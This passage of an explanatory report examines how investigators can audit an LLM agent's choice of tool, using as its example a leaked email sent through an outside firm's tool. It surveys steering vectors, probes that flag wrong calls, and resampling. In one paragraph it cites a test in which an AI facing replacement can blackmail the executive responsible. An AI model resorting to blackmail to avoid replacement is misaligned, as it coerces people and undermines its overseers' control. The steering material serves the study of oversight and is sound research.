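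The security officer could use the same idea. The company could add an email tool whose description states that an outside firm stores every attachment, and have the harness block and count calls to it. If the agent often tried to send confidential files with the tool, the company would know that stating the storage location wasn't enough to stop it.

### Which source the agent relied on

Before it acts, an agent reads tool metadata and may also read the user's instruction, earlier results, saved preferences and text from strangers. A company may want only some of these to determine what the agent does. An agent can take the correct action for a bad reason, for example because it followed an old note that happens to agree with the current instruction.

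Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested whether the label giving a statement's source affects which action a model chooses. They gave open-weight models 450 constructed tasks, added a statement to the input, and changed only its label, from trusted to untrusted. This altered the model's choice in 5.4 per cent of cases when the statement conflicted with the correct action, and in 1.7 per cent when the statement supported it. In the conflicting cases, the model went from wrong to right 4.0 per cent of the time and from right to wrong 1.2 per cent. The untrusted label therefore reduced the influence of conflicting statements, but they still lowered the models' support for the correct answer by about half as much as those labelled as trusted.

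Removing evidence can reveal an influence that is not visible when the model has the full input. In one of the tasks, a user authorised two bags for a flight, while an old saved preference said four. Qwen3-4B correctly answered two. When Liao and colleagues removed the user's authorisation, the model answered four, and when they removed the old preference as well, it went back to two. The old preference could affect the model, but the user's authorisation had overridden it in the first run, so an audit log of that run would have shown no problem.

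This pattern appeared in 2.4 per cent of comparisons. The tasks were designed to contain conflicting evidence, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the pattern occurs in everyday use. The source was also identified only by a label in the text. A real agent might receive the user's instruction and a web page through separate channels, and Liao and colleagues didn't test whether models keep track of those channels.

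### Choosing products and other companies' agents

Shopping experiments show a similar pattern in choices among outside suppliers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents a page of eight products and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. They fitted a conditional logit model with a separate coefficient for each factor. The agents preferred cheaper and better-rated products, but endorsements also strongly affected their choices. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time, the badge "Overall Pick" raised the figure to 24 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, 20 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 43 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8 and 9 per cent.

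Position affected choices here too, and the positions favoured varied by model. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The preferences also changed when a provider updated its model. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top. A company that measures its agent's criteria would therefore have to measure them again after every update, and it may not know when an update has happened. Blankenstein and colleagues had to rerun their DeepSeek tests because the provider had silently replaced the model partway through.

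*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies something closer to a choice between agents. In its simulated market, built largely at Microsoft, an assistant agent acts for a customer who wants a meal or a contractor. It searches for suitable businesses, exchanges messages with their agents and accepts an offer. All the models tested strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better offer did.

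Bansal and colleagues' market also shows that an agent with more options may not look at more of them. When they raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, most models still contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, and the customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. In a market like this, the message log is a better guide than the search results to which options an agent considered, because it records which businesses the agent asked for details.

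None of these experiments tested how an orchestrator picks a sub-agent for part of its own task, so there is little evidence here on delegation. An orchestrator choosing between `finance_writer` and `report_drafter` has no offers to compare, only descriptions, so the words "Expert agent" may well affect its choice as "Recommended" does for a tool. This is a guess based on the results for tools, and a company could test it with its own agents.

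### Testing the email choice

Suppose the company collects 100 past requests to email a report and reruns them with the office agent's model and its usual reasoning. It rotates the order of the three email tools, varies their descriptions and counts the calls to each tool without sending anything. The results below are invented.

| Descriptions in the input | `send_email` | `mail_send` | `email_send` |
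|---|---|---|---|
| As they were | 14 | 8 | 78 |
| "Recommended for reports" removed from `email_send` | 37 | 28 | 35 |
| "Recommended for reports" moved to `send_email` | 80 | 7 | 13 |
| Original descriptions, plus where each tool stores attachments | 69 | 9 | 22 |

The officer can now see that the delivery firm's tool led mainly because the firm recommended it. Without that recommendation, the agent used the three tools about equally, and when the company's own tool had the recommendation, the agent switched to that tool. The officer could also compare these results with the reasons the agent gave at the time.

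The last row shows that confidentiality can affect the agent's choice, which the decision record left unclear. When the descriptions state where attachments go, the agent mostly picks the company's own server. The company can therefore fix much of the problem by adding a sentence to each description, though 22 reports in 100 would still go to the delivery firm. The company might want a fixed rule for those.

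### What an average can say about one choice

The officer was asked about one email, and the experiment only gives averages over many requests. Those averages still limit the possible answers. The agent used `email_send` for 35 requests in 100 when there was no recommendation and for 78 in 100 when there was, so at least 43 of those 78 requests would have gone to another tool without the recommendation. If the leaked report was a typical request, the chance that the recommendation changed the agent's choice is at least 43/78, or about 55 per cent. That is useful, but it wouldn't settle a dispute with the delivery firm.

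The leaked report may also not have been typical. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini clearly preferred an email tool with a fuller description when only one of the three tools had one (β = 3.50). When two of the three had one, it preferred the tool without one (β = −1.83). The average over both cases was 0.55, which suggests a mild preference for fuller descriptions and describes neither case. An officer who relied on that average could get the direction of the effect wrong. A narrower test would be to rerun the original decision many times from its saved input, if the company had kept that input and could still use the same version of the model.

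For many purposes, though, a company needs to know how an agent chooses on average. It has to decide which tools to offer, how to describe them and which model to use, and these decisions affect thousands of future choices. Preferences measured over many runs are better evidence for these decisions than an explanation of any single run. They are also easier for an outsider to check, because anyone with access to the same model can repeat the experiment.

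A more serious limit is that an experiment tests only the features somebody thought to vary, and shows only that changing the input changed the choice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what models selected and not the process behind it. One model might treat "Recommended for reports" as evidence that a tool is good, while another might follow it as an instruction. Both could produce the same results, but a warning that suppliers praise their own products might change only the first model's choices.

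## The case for reading the choice from the model's internal states

Repeated trials show which changes to the input alter an agent's choice, but not what happens inside the model between the input and the call. If the model's hidden states encode the choice of `email_send` before it writes the tool's name, an investigator could try to measure the choice there. Like repeated trials, this measurement wouldn't depend on the agent's own account, but it would describe the choice in the case of the leaked email rather than an average over similar requests.

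The difficulty is knowing what to look for. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open-weight model, each hidden state is a list of 4,096 unlabeled numbers.

### Tool vectors

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, get around this by giving each tool a reference point, which they call a tool vector. They take two or three requests that ought to lead to the tool, such as "What is the weather in Tokyo?" for a weather tool. They run the model on each request and record the hidden state at the last token of the input, just before the model would write a tool's name. The tool vector is the average of these states:

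v = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

Here h₁ to hₙ are the hidden states for the n example requests. To predict the tool choice for a new request, the method computes the cosine similarity between the request's hidden state and each tool vector, much as a harness's search stage compares a request with tool descriptions. The prediction is the tool with the most similar vector.

The same vectors can change the choice. To move the model from tool a to tool b, Wu and colleagues add a multiple of the difference between the two vectors to the hidden state:

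h ← h + α · (v_b − v_a)

The number α sets the size of the change and is 0.7 in the main tests. The researchers make the change once, at the last token of the input, and let the model write its answer as usual. This method, called steering, tests whether the vectors affect the choice. If they only correlated with it, adding their difference shouldn't reliably produce calls to tool b.

The main test used 15 made-up tools, which give 210 ordered pairs, and requests that had not been used to build the vectors. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1 per cent of pairs. Random changes of the same size switched at most three of the 210 pairs.

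When Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B from one tool to another, the rest of the call sometimes adapted sensibly. For example, when they steered it from the weather tool to the search tool, it searched for "weather in Tokyo". But when they steered it from the alarm tool to the stock tool, it responded to "Set alarm for 7am" by looking up Apple's share price.

Many of the failures occur because some tools' names start with the same token. A change at the last layer affects only the first token of the answer, so it can't turn `get_weather` into `get_news`. Four of the 15 names begin with "get", which means 45 pairs can't be switched this way. The models switched tools in 72 to 99 per cent of the remaining 165 pairs.

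Part of a model's choice of tool seems to form before the model turns it into a name. Wu and colleagues removed the part of each steering direction that directly raises the scores of tool names. In the middle layers where steering had the clearest advantage over simply raising those scores, 92 to 100 per cent of the switches still occurred in all three models they examined in depth. At the last layer, at most two of the 210 pairs still switched, so steering there seems only to make the model more likely to write a particular word.

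### Tools that resemble each other

The office agent's three email tools are a harder case than weather and alarms, and steering worked less well on real tool lists.

| Tool list | Calls switched to the intended tool, range over eight models |
|---|---|
| 15 made-up tools | 56–78% |
| Airline customer service | 47–77% |
| Retail customer service | 10–77% |
| ToolBench, three tools in each of five domains | 23–37% |

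On ToolBench, a collection of real web services, steering moved 87 to 100 per cent of calls to the right domain, such as finance, but far fewer to the right tool. It never worked in the sampled pairs of tools from the same domain. Wu and colleagues conclude that the ToolBench vectors encode the domain, not the individual tool. However, the three tool names in each domain begin with the same token, and a change at the last layer can't switch the call from one such name to another. The model may have represented the difference between the tools even though this test couldn't detect it.

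Names also complicate the result closest to the officer's problem. Steering from `send_email` to `send_message` failed in all four trials on each of three models. Wu and colleagues attribute this to near-synonyms having almost parallel vectors, but the shared first word, "send", may also contribute. On Qwen 3 4B, the two vectors had a similarity of 0.89. The vectors for ordering food and booking a restaurant were about as similar, yet steering between those tools worked every time. `find_flights` and `search_flights` had even more similar vectors but different first words, and steering worked in two or three of four trials. With so few trials, it isn't clear how much of the failure comes from meaning and how much from spelling.

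The names of the office's email tools begin with three different words, so they wouldn't block steering in this way, but the tools' similarity would probably make it less reliable. In a larger test of 995 requests, each with ten similar candidates, steering switched 64 to 68 per cent of calls on three models. The rate was 47 to 57 per cent for the third of pairs with the most similar vectors, and 67 to 84 per cent for the least similar third.

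### Why a readable label is not yet a reason

A hidden state can carry information that the model doesn't use. The clearest evidence is a comparison on BFCL, a benchmark of function calls. Wu and colleagues matched requests to tool vectors in three instruction-tuned models and found the right tool for 53 to 74 per cent of requests. They also gave the requests alone to a small sentence encoder, a separate program that turns text into vectors. With no tool list and no access to the model, it found the right tool for 81 per cent.

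The tool may therefore be readable just because the hidden state reflects the topic of the request, such as the weather. Results from four base models, which had not had instruction training, fit this explanation. Their hidden states revealed the right tool for 61 to 82 per cent of requests, but the models wrote the right call for only 2 to 10 per cent.

Topic doesn't fully explain the results. On the airline list, where every tool concerns the same subject, a classifier trained on the hidden states of five models predicted the next call correctly 61 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with at most 57 per cent for always guessing the most common tool. Steering between airline-specific tools still worked in about half the pairs on two models.

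But even a perfect reading would show the officer only which tool the model is choosing, not why. The vector for `email_send` is the average state of a model that is about to call `email_send`, so a high similarity to it indicates that the call is coming. The similarity could be high because the tool's description contains "Recommended", because the tool came first in the list, or because the training data often mentioned the delivery firm.

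### Signs that a call may be wrong

Internal measurements can be useful as a warning even if they don't explain the model's choice. Wu and colleagues found that a model is more likely to pick the wrong tool when a request is about equally similar to two tool vectors. They measured the gap between the two highest similarities and tested how well it separated wrong calls from correct ones.

The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly picked wrong call looks riskier than a randomly picked correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table compares the gap with two signals from the model's output probabilities, one based on the first token of the candidate names and one on the full names.

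| Model | Wrong calls | Gap between tool vectors | First-token probabilities | Full-name probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 495 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 of 496 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61 of 455 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 469 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The gap clearly beats the first-token probabilities on every model except Qwen. The full-name probabilities do about as well as the gap and don't require reading hidden states, but computing them takes more than twice as long as processing the input. Wu and colleagues didn't set a threshold at which a harness should stop a call, because they had so few errors to learn from.

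In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) read the model's internal states slightly later, after the model has written the call but before the harness runs it. They combine the last-layer hidden states at the tool's name, its arguments and the closing bracket, and train a small neural network on them to label each call correct or wrong. A call counts as wrong if its tool name or arguments differ from those in a reference answer, but the label doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

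The network labelled 86 per cent of calls correctly for GPT-OSS-20B, 73 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 74 per cent for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. However, 83 per cent of the Qwen model's calls were correct, so labelling all of them as correct would have scored higher than the network did. The results for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama cover all 2,411 calls in the dataset, although Healy and colleagues describe setting aside only a fifth for testing. Those two results may include calls that the network saw in training.

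A simpler method, running each request three times and checking whether the calls agreed, was more accurate overall, labelling 94 to 95 per cent of calls correctly. For GPT-OSS-20B, it caught 79 per cent of the wrong calls, against 53 per cent for Healy and colleagues' network. They claim that the network has higher recall, meaning that it catches a larger share of the wrong calls, but the 86 per cent figure they give for this model averages over correct and wrong calls. The network's advantage is speed, since it needs only the run that produced the call.

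### The decision to call any tool

Researchers have got further with the narrower question of whether a model will call a tool or answer in text. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a single verb can determine this in coding tasks. Qwen3-8B calls its coding tool when asked to "write" a function, but replies in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They built 500 pairs of prompts that differ only in such a verb, used only pairs in which the verb flipped the decision, and turned off the model's reasoning mode. The model begins every tool call with a special marker, so its first token reveals the decision.

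They then used activation patching, copying the hidden state from a "write" run into the matching "discuss" run one layer at a time. At layer 24, the copied state produced a tool call in every test pair. They averaged the difference between the two kinds of run at that layer to get a tool-call vector. Adding this vector to "discuss" runs made the model call the tool every time, and subtracting it from "write" runs stopped every call.

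Gong and colleagues argue that the prompt creates an impulse to call the tool even without the word "write", and that the word "discuss" suppresses it. They removed parts of the prompt and measured the probability of a call.

| Parts of the prompt present | Neutral request | Request to discuss or analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool schemas and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions and tool schemas | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |
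| Role instructions and format template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The template, which shows the model how to write a tool call, is enough to make the model call a tool by default. The tool schemas make that default depend on the request.

To see how the suppression works, Gong and colleagues split part of the computation in layers 20 to 23 into 655,360 features, each responding to particular kinds of text. Features that were more active for "discuss" requests contributed nearly twice as much to the difference as features more active for "write" requests. Turning off five suppressing features made the model call the tool in 25.5 per cent of the "discuss" runs. This supports the suppression account, though most of the suppression comes from other features.

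Gong and colleagues could label groups of features by the texts that activate them, so these features come closer to a reason in words than a tool vector does. One label, "non-necessity", covers features suggesting that no tool is needed. Their work also suggests that an agent may call a tool by default, because nothing in the request suppressed the call. An agent required to record a positive reason for its choice would then give one, whether or not such a reason had played any part.

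The vector also works outside coding. After adjusting its length, Gong and colleagues used it to start and stop calls in all 100 test pairs about sending email. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, it stopped 36.7 per cent of calls and turned 70.0 per cent of text replies into calls. They found the same pattern of suppression in seven models, but the vector transferred much less well in one, Granite 3.3 8B.

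Gong and colleagues didn't test whether the model called the right tool, and the decision to call a tool seems to be largely separate from the choice of which one. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that, in five models, steering along a single direction raised the rate of tool calls from near zero to near one, while the models mostly kept to the tool that suited the task. Even under steering, 99 per cent of calls on school maths problems went to the calculator. A vector that predicts whether the office agent is about to call a tool would therefore be of little use for predicting which email tool it will call.

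Reasoning makes it harder to decide when to read the choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The classifiers could predict whether a model would call a tool before it had written any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. These early predictions agreed with predictions from the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time, but a measurement at a single point could miss a choice that changed during the reasoning. Steering at the strongest setting flipped the decision in 11 to 79 per cent of cases, and the written reasoning often supported the new action.

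### What a steering test can hide

Much of the evidence that these vectors affect a model's choices comes from steering, so the side effects of steering matter. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) examined attempts to correct a model's choice among four actions: calling a tool, asking for missing information, answering directly and declining. They trained a classifier to recognise hidden states associated with a particular error, and steered the model away from that error whenever the classifier detected such a state.

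On Phi-3.5-mini, this produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions. The classifier flagged 200 wrong decisions and 93 correct ones. Of the wrong decisions, 107 became correct, 46 changed to a different wrong action, and 47 stayed the same. Of the correct decisions, 52 became wrong.

In five of the seven models tested, the chosen direction clearly beat random directions. But on Mistral-7B, steering in random directions gained an average of 29 correct decisions, compared with 12 for the chosen direction. Steering toward an outcome can evidently change a decision without isolating what the model normally uses to make it. Li and Li also found that the layers where a classifier could recognise an error were often poor places to correct it.

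Only one of three further models, Qwen3-8B, qualified as repaired under the rules Li and Li had set in advance. Steering made none of its correct decisions wrong, but it was applied to only six of them.

### An internal record of the email choice

Suppose the company runs the office agent's model on its own machines and wants to log the choice of email tool. It must first build the vectors. Wu and colleagues average the hidden states from requests that should lead to a given tool, but a request to email a report gives no reason to choose `send_email` over `mail_send`. The company could instead group past runs by the tool the model actually called and average the hidden states in each group. It would need one set of vectors for the moment before the reasoning and another for the moment before the tool's name. The figures below are invented.

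| Moment | `send_email` | `mail_send` | `email_send` | Gap between the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.003 |
| Just before the tool's name | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.973 | 0.031 |

The officer could see from this that the three tools were nearly tied at first and that the model had moved toward `email_send` by the time it finished reasoning. That would be a good reason to read the 180 tokens of reasoning in between.

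The small initial gap is harder to interpret. The warning signal in Wu and colleagues' tests applies to requests with one right tool. Here, all three email tools can send the report, so small gaps may be normal. A small gap also doesn't show that the model compared the tools, because a request to send an email may lie close to all three vectors.

The record has no entry for "Recommended", reliability or data location. To find out whether the recommendation mattered, the officer would have to run the request again without it and see how the similarities changed. Measuring similarities could be more informative than counting calls, because when Wu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of steering, the similarities changed smoothly, while the call switched at a single point. Removing the recommendation might therefore reduce the similarity to `email_send` even in a run where the model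 still calls it, which would help in investigating a single leaked email.

### Access, cost and sub-agents

All these experiments used open-weight models, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. A company that uses a commercial model through an API can't read its hidden states. The provider could calculate the gap and return it with each tool call, but the company would have to trust the figure. The vectors would also need rebuilding for each new model. Wu and colleagues failed to transfer a vector from one model family to another, and Healy and colleagues trained a separate network for every model.

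Reading a choice takes little compute once the vectors exist. On models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, calculating the gap added less than a tenth of a millisecond. The comparison should remain a small part of the total compute on a frontier model, though none of these studies measured it there.

Finding out how the choice arose takes much more computation. Wu and colleagues swapped the output of each of 306 components in Gemma 3 4B between requests for ten pairs of tools, roughly 3,000 runs in total. The same procedure on Qwen 3 4B, a model of similar size, comes to almost 12,000 runs. Gong and colleagues also needed additional trained networks to break the computation down into features. A provider might do this once for an important model, but would be unlikely to do it for every disputed email.

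It is also uncertain how well tool vectors would work over a long task, because Wu and colleagues steered only single requests. In 20 multi-step airline tasks, they instead replaced each model's tool choices with those they read from its hidden states. The change in success rate ranged from −30 to +5 percentage points across models.

None of the studies tests how an orchestrator chooses a sub-agent. If the orchestrator delegates through a tool call, the company could build vectors for `finance_writer` and `report_drafter` as it would for the email tools, and might have the same trouble with similar options. The company could not read `finance_writer`'s own choices this way, because that sub-agent's hidden states are on another company's machines.

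## Whether there were options to record, and whether asking for them changes the choice

The office agent's decision record listed `send_email`, `mail_send` and `email_send` as the options it had weighed. All three were in the candidate set, so the list would pass a check against the harness's records. But a model can produce such a list by copying the names of similar tools from its input, even if it would never have used them. The list accurately records rejected options only if the agent might actually have chosen them.

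A "live" option could be one the agent might have picked from exactly the same input if the random draws had come out differently. It could also be one the agent would have picked if something in the input, such as the option's price, had been different. An agent that always compares three prices and takes the cheapest tool will never pick the other two from the same input, even though it compared them. Testing the second meaning requires experiments that change the input, like the ones with the word "Recommended". An investigator can test the first, narrower meaning with the model's token probabilities or by running the decision again.

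### From token probabilities to tool probabilities

A tool's name usually takes several tokens, so the probability of its first token isn't the probability that the agent chooses that tool. Suppose the office agent needs the board members' addresses and could look in any of three places. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Tool | Probability of the first token | Probability of the rest, given the first token | Probability of the tool |
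|---|---|---|---|
| `get_contacts` | "get": 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| `get_calendar` | "get": 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| `search_files` | "search": 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The first token's probabilities alone make `search_files` look unlikely, although it is the most probable of the three tools. Software that always takes the most probable next token would write "get", then "contacts", and so call a less probable tool. An ordinary log also lacks some of the numbers in this table, because the model computes next-token probabilities only for the steps in the name it writes. If two tool names had begun with "search", the company would have had to run the model again on each one to find its probability.

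The probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature. The model first gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores with

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a customer-service agent with four possible actions, each treated as one token. With the same raw scores, looking up the order has a probability of 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.45 at a temperature of 2. Denying the request goes from 0.001 to 0.08. Some software also discards all but the few likeliest tokens before it draws one, which can reduce an option's chance to exactly zero. Whether an option was live therefore depends partly on settings that a developer chose, and a record of probabilities should include them.

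Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centric Research*, avoid the problem of long names by giving each option a one-token marker. They trained a small model to make ten kinds of decision in scientific research and turned its probabilities into shortlists. To do this, they gave each option a score of 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for that option. Using cases with known answers, they set a threshold that about 95 per cent of the right options' scores fell below. Each shortlist contains every option that scores at or below the threshold. In testing, the shortlists held 1.5 options on average and included the right one 97.1 per cent of the time.

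A shortlist like this would be a compact record of the close alternatives. But building one requires cases with known answers, and Zeng and colleagues took theirs from rules they had programmed. When another model labelled 60 cases from an earlier version, it agreed with the rules 25 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. They list tool selection among the decisions the approach should cover, but they didn't test it. A company that relabelled its tools A to L to get comparable probabilities might also change the agent's choices, since models are sensitive to names.

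Many companies can't get the probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI's programming interface could return up to 20 candidate tokens per position for its ordinary chat models, but none for reasoning models such as o1 and o3. Anthropic's interface returned none for any model. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, notes that hosted services don't fully expose how they run a model or draw its tokens.

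### Why the probability is high after the reasoning

The office agent wrote 180 tokens of reasoning before it named `email_send`, and by then the choice was probably almost settled. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes a model's uncertainty about a question from its uncertainty once it has followed a particular line of reasoning. For a tool, the two are related by

p(tool | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(tool | x, r)

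where x is the input and the sum covers every passage of reasoning r that the model might write.

Suppose the agent settles on `email_send` in 65 per cent of those passages and on `send_email` in the rest. If the probability of `email_send` is 0.99 after the first kind of passage and 0.02 after the second, its overall probability is 0.65 × 0.99 + 0.35 × 0.02, or about 0.65. The log of the leaked email would show 0.99. An officer who relied on that figure alone would conclude that there had been no real alternative, even though about a third of runs would have used the company's own server.

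*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found this effect in models that answer questions about images. As the reasoning went on, the probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. It was also higher when the reasoning mentioned the answer more often. A high probability late in the reasoning mainly shows that the answer fits what the model has already written.

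### Running the decision again

Resampling avoids the problem. The officer restores the input that the model had before it began to reason, runs the model 20 times, and stops each run before the tool call is carried out. The results below are invented for illustration, with intervals from Wilson's method, a standard one for small counts.

| Tool | Calls in 20 runs | 95% interval for its long-run share |
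|---|---|---|
| `email_send` | 13 | 43–82% |
| `send_email` | 7 | 18–57% |
| `mail_send` | 0 | 0–16% |

The agent could have chosen the company's own server, so its record was right to list that option. The 20 runs don't support the record's claim about `mail_send`, but they can't rule out that the agent would use it one time in ten. With 200 runs and the same proportions, the interval for `email_send` would narrow to 58–71 per cent. The same procedure works for the choice of `finance_writer`, as long as the harness stops the run before the sub-agent starts.

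The reruns have to repeat the original conditions. Hydari and Iqbal list what to freeze, including the retrieved documents, the agent's memory, the tool list and the model's version. But the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws, has to vary, because repeating the seed too should only reproduce the original call. Setting the temperature to zero to get a single answer can change how the agent behaves. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a coding agent solved 31.4 per cent of its tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4 per cent at zero, and its results still varied slightly between runs at zero.

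The spread of choices across repeated runs shows what the agent tends to do with a given input. It doesn't show that the model came close to choosing `send_email` in the run that leaked the figures, because its reasoning in that run may have gone straight to `email_send`. If all 20 runs had used `email_send`, the model could still have considered the other tools, since a careful comparison can give the same result every time.

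An investigator can learn more by restarting from different points within the original reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, did this with four reasoning models in a test scenario where an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and can blackmail the executive responsible. For each model they took 20 passages of reasoning that ended in blackmail, and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. They then measured how much the outcomes changed when the model wrote something different in place of a sentence S:

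importance(S) = D_KL[p(outcome | a different sentence) ‖ p(outcome | S)]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. This measure alone didn't separate the important kinds of sentence from the rest, partly because an idea that Macar and colleagues removed often reappeared a few sentences later. When they resampled until the idea no longer reappeared, sentences that laid out a plan affected the outcome more than most others.

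For the office agent, the officer could look for the sentence after which every continuation uses `email_send`. If 13 of 20 runs use `email_send` when restarted before the fourth sentence, and all 20 do when restarted after that sentence, `send_email` probably stopped being an option at the fourth sentence. Restarting partway through requires the reasoning text, so a company that receives only a summary can restart only from the beginning.

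Cost is the main limit that Macar and colleagues give. Twenty reruns of the email step would take about 126,000 input tokens and 4,800 output tokens, which is affordable for one disputed email and wasteful for every calendar lookup. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which resamples the actions of coding agents to train them, picks at most four steps per run by the score

score = H · (1 + λ · type)

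H measures how uncertain the model was about the tokens of its call, λ is a weight, and "type" runs from 0 for reading a file to 1 for editing one. A company could set "type" to 1 for emails to outsiders. But if an agent reasons first, H may be close to zero by the time it writes the call, so the leaked email could have scored too low for anyone to examine it. Designs that sample several proposals before each action avoid this problem.

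### Whether a model holds several candidates at once

Interpretability research offers more direct evidence that a model can represent an option it doesn't use. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Internal representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. The model ended the line with "rabbit", but when researchers suppressed that representation, it ended the line with "habit" instead. This is about as strong as evidence of a rejected option gets, because the model had already represented "habit" and used it once "rabbit" was unavailable.

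*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) turns this into a general test. A model plans if it represents a later word in advance and that representation influences the words before it. Otherwise it improvises, and picks the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) looked beyond poetry, testing models on artificial grammars, path-finding and ordinary text. The models kept some information about correct continuations that they didn't use, and how far ahead they planned depended on the task. *ParaScopes* (2025) studied small models and recovered information equivalent to at least five tokens of upcoming text, roughly the length of a tool's name. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) cautions that researchers may decode a plan that has no effect on the output, and counts a plan as active only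 if changing the hidden states changes what the model writes.

It is unclear when a reasoning model settles on a choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted tool calls from a model's hidden states before any reasoning. The predictions became much less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered by the end, which suggests that the choice becomes open again during reasoning in at least some cases. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a different pattern in a model that decides whether to intervene. With reasoning turned on, the model's hidden states before the reasoning added little to what the input text already showed about the decision, but with reasoning turned off, the decision could be predicted almost perfectly from hidden states at the same position (an AUROC of 0.997, against 0.621 from the text alone).

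None of this work shows that a model represents both `send_email` and `email_send` as candidates before choosing one. Gong and colleagues say that even the simpler decision of whether to call a tool at all was largely uncharacterised before their study. Evidence about tool choice is also harder to interpret than evidence from the couplet. The word "habit" wasn't in the prompt, so finding it inside the model was informative. The names of all 12 tools are in the office agent's input, so a researcher who found a trace of `send_email` in the hidden states might only have found that the model had read the list. The suppression test would be more convincing if someone could suppress `email_send` without disturbing the two tools that resemble it.

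### Whether asking for options changes the choice

If an agent has to list its options before it names a tool, and it writes "`send_email` would also work", that sentence becomes part of the input from which it generates the name. The request for a list may therefore lead the agent to consider `send_email` when it otherwise wouldn't have. The record would then be accurate partly because the agent had to fill it in, and the agent might choose a different tool than it would have without the request.

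Listing the options can change the choice only if the model writes the list before choosing. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a study of models that act on visual input, uses this fact as a test, since reasoning can alter a decision only when it's written beforehand. The text of a reason field inside a tool call comes too late to affect the choice of that tool, but it can affect later steps because it stays in the model's input. The field's presence in the schema might still affect the choice.

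Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, tested a field of this kind. They added a "think" parameter to every tool in ToolBench and ran seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of tasks completed rose by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model. They had refined the field's instructions over five rounds of feedback, so a field added without that refinement may help less. They didn't report how many extra tokens the field used, or how much of the gain came from better choices of tool and how much from better arguments.

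*Brief Is Better* (2026) comes closest to measuring the choice itself. It varied how much a model could reason before it called a function. With no reasoning, the model picked the wrong function from the list in 30.5 per cent of tasks. With 32 tokens, which it mostly used to name the right function, that fell to 1.5 per cent. With 256 tokens, it rose again to 28.0 per cent, and in another 18.0 per cent of tasks the model called a function that didn't exist. The best length may well differ for other models, but a form that asks for options, a reason and grounds for rejection would easily exceed 32 tokens.

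Requiring models to deliberate can also reduce accuracy. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, told six models to use tools only if necessary, which reduced accuracy by 1.0 percentage point on average compared with a neutral prompt. When the models also had to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, the reduction was 15.8 points, and they made 0.82 fewer calls per task. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), turning on general-purpose models' built-in reasoning did not improve tool selection overall.

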